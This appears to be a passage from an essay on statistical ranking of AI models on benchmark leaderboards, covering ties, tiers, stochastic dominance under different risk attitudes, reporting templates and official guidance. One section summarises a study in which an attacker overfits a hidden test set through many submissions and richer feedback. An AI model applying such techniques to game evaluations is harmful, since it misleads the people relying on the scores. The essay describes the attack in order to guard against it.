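| Incomparable | Evaluators in the class disagree about the order | Confirm the disagreement | Work out their own attitude to risk |

A tie is the hardest conclusion to establish. *SOTA or Luck?* examines a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified in which two submissions share first place because each solved 396 of the 500 problems. Their true success rates could still easily differ by a few percentage points. A tester would need about 7,000 separate tasks per model to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally good models at this level are within 2 percentage points of each other.

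Huang gives each pair of models one of five labels instead of a tier. A pair is "unsupported" if the comparison needs a kind of task that one model never attempted, "verifier-sensitive" if experts and an automatic judge pick different winners, and "target-sensitive" if the conclusion depends on the mix of tasks. In simulations with known answers, the five labels were right in 96% to 100% of runs. But "underpowered", the label for most of the top SWE-bench pairs, applies if either the confidence interval includes zero or the lead is below a practical margin of 2 points. Two models that are almost certainly within a point of each other therefore get the same label as two that nobody has tested enough. None of the five labels covers evaluators' attitudes to risk.

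### What a tier means

Two studies from autumn 2026 show how much a tier depends on the question being asked. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a leaderboard that people can check while the tests are still running. Like the sequential dominance test described earlier, the method uses bets. For every pair of models, an imaginary gambler bets that one will outscore the other on the next test question. The method starts with every possible ordering of the models and discards an ordering once the bets that should lose if it were correct have, on average, multiplied the gambler's money by 20. It then reports only what all the remaining orderings have in common.

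In simulations with six equally good models and 200 checks, ordinary rank intervals made at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs. The new method did so in 1.6%. Khosravi and Huo also applied the new method to old results for 395 models. It had certified 86% of the true orderings halfway through MMLU and 99.6% by the end. The top models were harder to separate, and at the halfway point the method had certified only 50% of the orderings among the best twenty.

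"True" here means the order on the full benchmark. By the end, the method has used every question, so hardly any uncertainty about that order is left, but the order might still change on new questions. *SOTA or Luck?* accounts for this by treating a benchmark's tasks as a sample from a larger pool. It redraws the tasks many times and records how often each model takes each rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redraws, and the third-placed submission in 26.4%. The leading tier contains 13 of the 173 entries.

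The same study estimates that luck adds 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' scores, because models that happened to get favourable tasks are more likely to rank at the top. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

The two studies also define tiers differently. In *SOTA or Luck?*, a tier is a group of models whose ranges of plausible ranks all have at least one rank in common. The ranges cover 80% of the redraws by default, and raising that to 99% expands the leading tier from 13 entries to 29. For Khosravi and Huo, a model's tier depends on how many models form a certified chain above it, so tier 1 includes every model that has no certified orderings yet. Halfway through another benchmark, ARC-Challenge, the method had certified none of the orderings among the top twenty models. Nearly all of them were therefore in tier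 1, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that they were equally good.

Both studies rank models by average score, so neither can detect a disagreement about risk. More data would only strengthen the evidence that B has the higher average, without showing that B sometimes scores zero. A tester could adapt Khosravi and Huo's method by running it on capped scores, once for each cap from 1 to 10, with a tenth of the permitted error rate each time. If the method ranked A above B with a cap of 5 and B above A with a cap of 9, the leaderboard could report the pair as incomparable. Stopping other tests early could free up money for these runs. On MMLU, deciding whether each of the 395 models belonged in the top three took only 6.2% of the full evaluation.

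### Undominated but never first

When some models are incomparable, leaderboard publishers also have to decide which models to show first. They could list the undominated models, as the GSD-front does, but that list can include models that no evaluator in the class would rank first.

Suppose we add a fifth model, E, to the running example. (It is unrelated to the E in the earlier comparison of mean-risk rules.) It scores 0, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 9. E is undominated. A, C and D cannot second-order dominate it because their means are lower than its mean of 7.1. B cannot either, because its two lowest scores add up to 6 and E's add up to 7.

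Suppose a deployer sends each task to A or B at random, with equal odds. The table gives the mean scores assigned by evaluators who count points only up to a cap.

| Cap | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 5.90 | 6.60 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| B | 4.50 | 5.40 | 6.20 | 7.00 | 7.50 |
| Even mix of A and B | 4.75 | 5.65 | 6.40 | 7.00 | 7.25 |
| E | 4.50 | 5.40 | 6.30 | 7.00 | 7.10 |

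The mix is at least as good as E at every cap, including those below 5. Because the capped evaluators determine second-order dominance, every risk-averse evaluator also finds the mix at least as good as E. For each of them, the mix's mean utility is the average of A's and B's, so A or B must be at least as good as E. Which one varies by evaluator, but no risk-averse evaluator ranks E strictly first. The deployer can pick whichever of A and B they prefer and doesn't need to use the mix.

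This check goes back to Fishburn (1974), in *Convex stochastic dominance with continuous distribution functions*. A companion paper, *Convex stochastic dominance with finite consequence sets* (1974), covers outcomes with finitely many values, such as scores from 0 to 10. Bawa and colleagues (1985) supplied algorithms in *On determination of stochastic dominance optimal sets*. Post (2001), in *Testing for Stochastic Dominance with Diversification Possibilities*, points out that comparing pairs is not enough when there are more than two options.

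In *Dominance and Optimality*, Cheng and Börgers (2023) prove the general result that a model is strictly first for some evaluator in the class exactly when no other model, and no mix of other models, dominates it. The result needs "strictly" because an evaluator who is indifferent between all scores would rank every model equal first. Less trivially, the evaluator who counts points only up to 8 ranks A, B and E equal first.

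*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) draws the same distinction for people who are unsure of probabilities instead of utilities, and notes that the two lists are the same if mixes count as options. For options scored on several criteria, *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* describes a linear program that tests whether an option could be best. If the option could not be best, the program also returns a mix that dominates it, so a leaderboard could show readers the models in the mix that dominates E.

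Leaving E off the list is safe only under certain conditions:

- The evaluators must be risk-averse or risk-neutral. A company that discards every answer scoring below 7 is neither, and it would rank E first, because E reaches 7 on 90% of tasks, B on 80% and A on 70%.
- The deployer must be able to use both A and B. Without A, someone who values points equally up to 7, slightly less from 7 to 8, and not at all above 8 would rank E first.
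- The data must be good enough. The mix and E are exactly level at a cap of 8, so in a real sample chance would decide which was ahead, and E's status would be unresolved.

A leaderboard should therefore let users remove the models they can't use and then repeat the check.

### Ways to show the gaps

Several formats can show that A and B have no agreed order. Each hides something.

| Format | What it shows for A, B, C and D | What it hides |
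|---|---|---|
| Diagram with arrows for second-order dominance | Arrows from A to C and from A to D, with B on its own | The size of each difference, and whether a missing arrow means incomparable or unresolved |
| Quantile curves | A never below C, and every other pair crossing | That every risk-averse evaluator finds A at least as good as D |
| CVaR curves | A never below C or D, and crossing B at 55% | How few tasks lie behind the left end of each curve |
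| Best model for each range of risk aversion | B up to a = 0.126, then A | The assumed shape of the utility function, and the order of the other models |
| Filter by risk tolerance | One complete ranking at the user's setting | That a slightly different setting might reverse it |

The diagram's main fault is that readers can't tell unresolved pairs from incomparable ones. Using a dotted line for unresolved pairs and no line for incomparable ones would fix this. Curves become unreadable with twenty models, so it makes sense to draw them only for the potentially best models.

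The table of ranges seems the most useful format for a deployer, but few people know their value of a. A leaderboard could instead ask which guaranteed score they would find exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 10. A risk-neutral person answers 5, and an exponential evaluator at the switch point between A and B answers 3.5. If each model had attempted 1,000 separate tasks, with scores in the same proportions as before, a 95% interval for the switch point would run from about a = 0.08 to 0.18. The table would then look like this:

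| Guaranteed score | Risk aversion a | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.0 | Below 0.08 | B |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 0.08 to 0.18 | Unresolved |
| Below 3.0 | Above 0.18 | A |

A and B are incomparable for the class as a whole, and the comparison is also unresolved for the evaluators in the middle row. The choice matters little to those evaluators, because their certainty equivalents for A and B differ by an estimated 0.3 points or so at most. The boundaries are approximate because they assume exponential utility. The evaluator who counts points only up to 8 would answer 4.0 and be indifferent between A and B.

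Neither *SOTA or Luck?* nor Khosravi and Huo tested whether readers understand their tiers and intervals. The statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter raised a similar problem with school and hospital league tables in 1996, arguing that the results were often too uncertain to support a ranking. Their argument supports printing intervals, but it doesn't show whether parents or patients read them correctly. A simple experiment could show deployers one of the formats above and ask which model a very cautious hospital should choose, and whether more testing would settle the order. Deployers who mistake "incomparable" for "tied" would get both questions wrong.

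### What richer reports give away

Detailed reports also give developers more information to exploit. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) compares two leaderboards that keep their test questions hidden. One reveals a model's average score only when that score sets a new record. The other reveals a model's results on every task group, as long as no earlier submission dominates those results.

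In the simulation, an attacker submitted thousands of random routers, programs that send each prompt to one of two models, and used the feedback to build a final router. With the richer feedback, the attacker came first on the reused test but not on fresh questions in 95% of trials on average. With the single score, this happened in 49% of trials. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, it happened in 99.2% of trials with the richer feedback and 0.8% with the single score.

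The problem probably extends to reports about risk. Publishing a full score distribution on a scale from 0 to 10 reveals ten capped means, which act as ten criteria that evaluators weight differently. Capped means overlap heavily, though, so they may leak less information than ten unrelated tasks would. The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. A leaderboard could limit submissions, or calculate its detailed reports from fresh tasks used only once.

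### A reporting template

A report on models that may be incomparable needs seven entries. For the running example, with 1,000 tasks per model, they might read:

1. Outcome scale: 0 to 10, where 0 means that the user has to discard the work and start again.
2. Admitted risk attitudes: everyone who prefers higher scores and is not risk-seeking.
3. Threshold: none, so each verdict refers to exact dominance. A report that uses almost dominance should give the violation ratio and its upper limit.
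4. Prompt mix: the share of each type of task, with separate results for any type that a deployer might use heavily.
5. Sample size: 1,000 separate tasks per model, attempted once each. Any outcome that never occurred could still have a frequency of up to about 0.3%.
6. Verdict for each pair.
7. Switch points, with intervals where possible.

The last two entries fit in one table. The switch points are for exponential utility.

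| Pair | Verdict | Reason | Switch point (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Incomparable | B has the higher mean, but also zeros | 0.13 |
| A and C | A is better over scores from 4 to 7 | A has fewer low scores at every level in that range | None |
| A and D | Unresolved | A has fewer very low scores, but either could have the higher mean | None |
| B and C | Incomparable | B has the higher mean, but also zeros | 0.23 |
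| B and D | Incomparable | B has the higher mean, but also zeros | 0.17 |
| C and D | Incomparable | D has the higher mean, but a lower worst score | 0.44 |

The verdict on A and D reflects uncertainty about their means. Model A second-order dominates D if these are the true distributions, but their measured means are equal, and 1,000 tasks leave the difference uncertain by about 0.13 points either way. If D's true mean were slightly higher, a risk-neutral evaluator would prefer D. Evaluators who set a practical margin of 0.2 points in advance could report that A is at least as good as D to within that margin, which is probably all a deployer needs to know.

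Twenty models would need 190 rows. The leaderboard could show the rows for the potentially best models and put the rest in a file.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers the entries about measurement better than those about risk. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark tests of language models, mainly for technical staff. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says the draft has three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to NIST, a related document, AI 800-3, uses data from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how statistical models can measure uncertainty more precisely. That should help with unresolved pairs, but a more precise average cannot settle a disagreement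 about how much risk matters.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the template. It is guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of nine countries and the European Union. It tells testers to report standard errors or intervals, use enough test items, and match the statistic to the purpose, such as mean accuracy for typical performance or worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It also calls summary statistics insufficient on their own and asks testers to keep full logs.

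This advice works for a tester with one client and one purpose, but a public leaderboard has many readers, some of whom need the mean while others need the worst cases. The guidance leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope, so it gives no rule for cases where the two statistics favour different models. Its requirement to keep logs may be the most useful part, because anyone with the score for each task can calculate every entry in the template. Readers can do this only if the logs are published.

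In August 2026, NIST (2026) invited people who use evaluation reports, including procurement specialists, to comment on AI 200-2, another draft of related guidance. Those readers are well placed to ask for score distributions and switch points.

### Choosing one model anyway

A report that leaves A and B unranked is still useful to a deployer who has to choose one model. It rules out C and probably D, and the remaining choice depends on a judgment that only the deployer can make. Listing B first because of its mean would make that judgment for the deployer without saying so.

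Some deployers won't know their own attitude to risk. Manski (2008) argues in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* that any decision rule that respects dominance counts as rational, and that maximising expected utility has no special status. On this view, a deployer who can't decide between A and B may pick either. That seems right for a company that bears its own losses, but a hospital choosing on behalf of its patients owes them a better reason than that either choice was allowed.

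A deployer who can at least give a range for their risk aversion, a, can compare the most they could lose by choosing each model. Suppose the range is 0 to 0.3. They would lose at most 0.5 points by choosing A, if they turn out to be risk-neutral, and up to 1.08 points by choosing B, if a is 0.3, so A is the safer choice. If the range is only 0 to 0.15, they would lose at most about 0.12 points by choosing B, which becomes the safer choice. This rule always gives an answer, and it shows the range the deployer assumed so that others can dispute it.

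Deployers who regularly replace their models can also end up with a worse model through a series of defensible switches. Someone using A could switch to B, since the two are incomparable, and later switch from B to D for the same reason. Yet every risk-averse evaluator finds A at least as good as D, and most would find it better. Before each switch, the deployer should therefore compare the new model with every model still available, including those they have stopped using.
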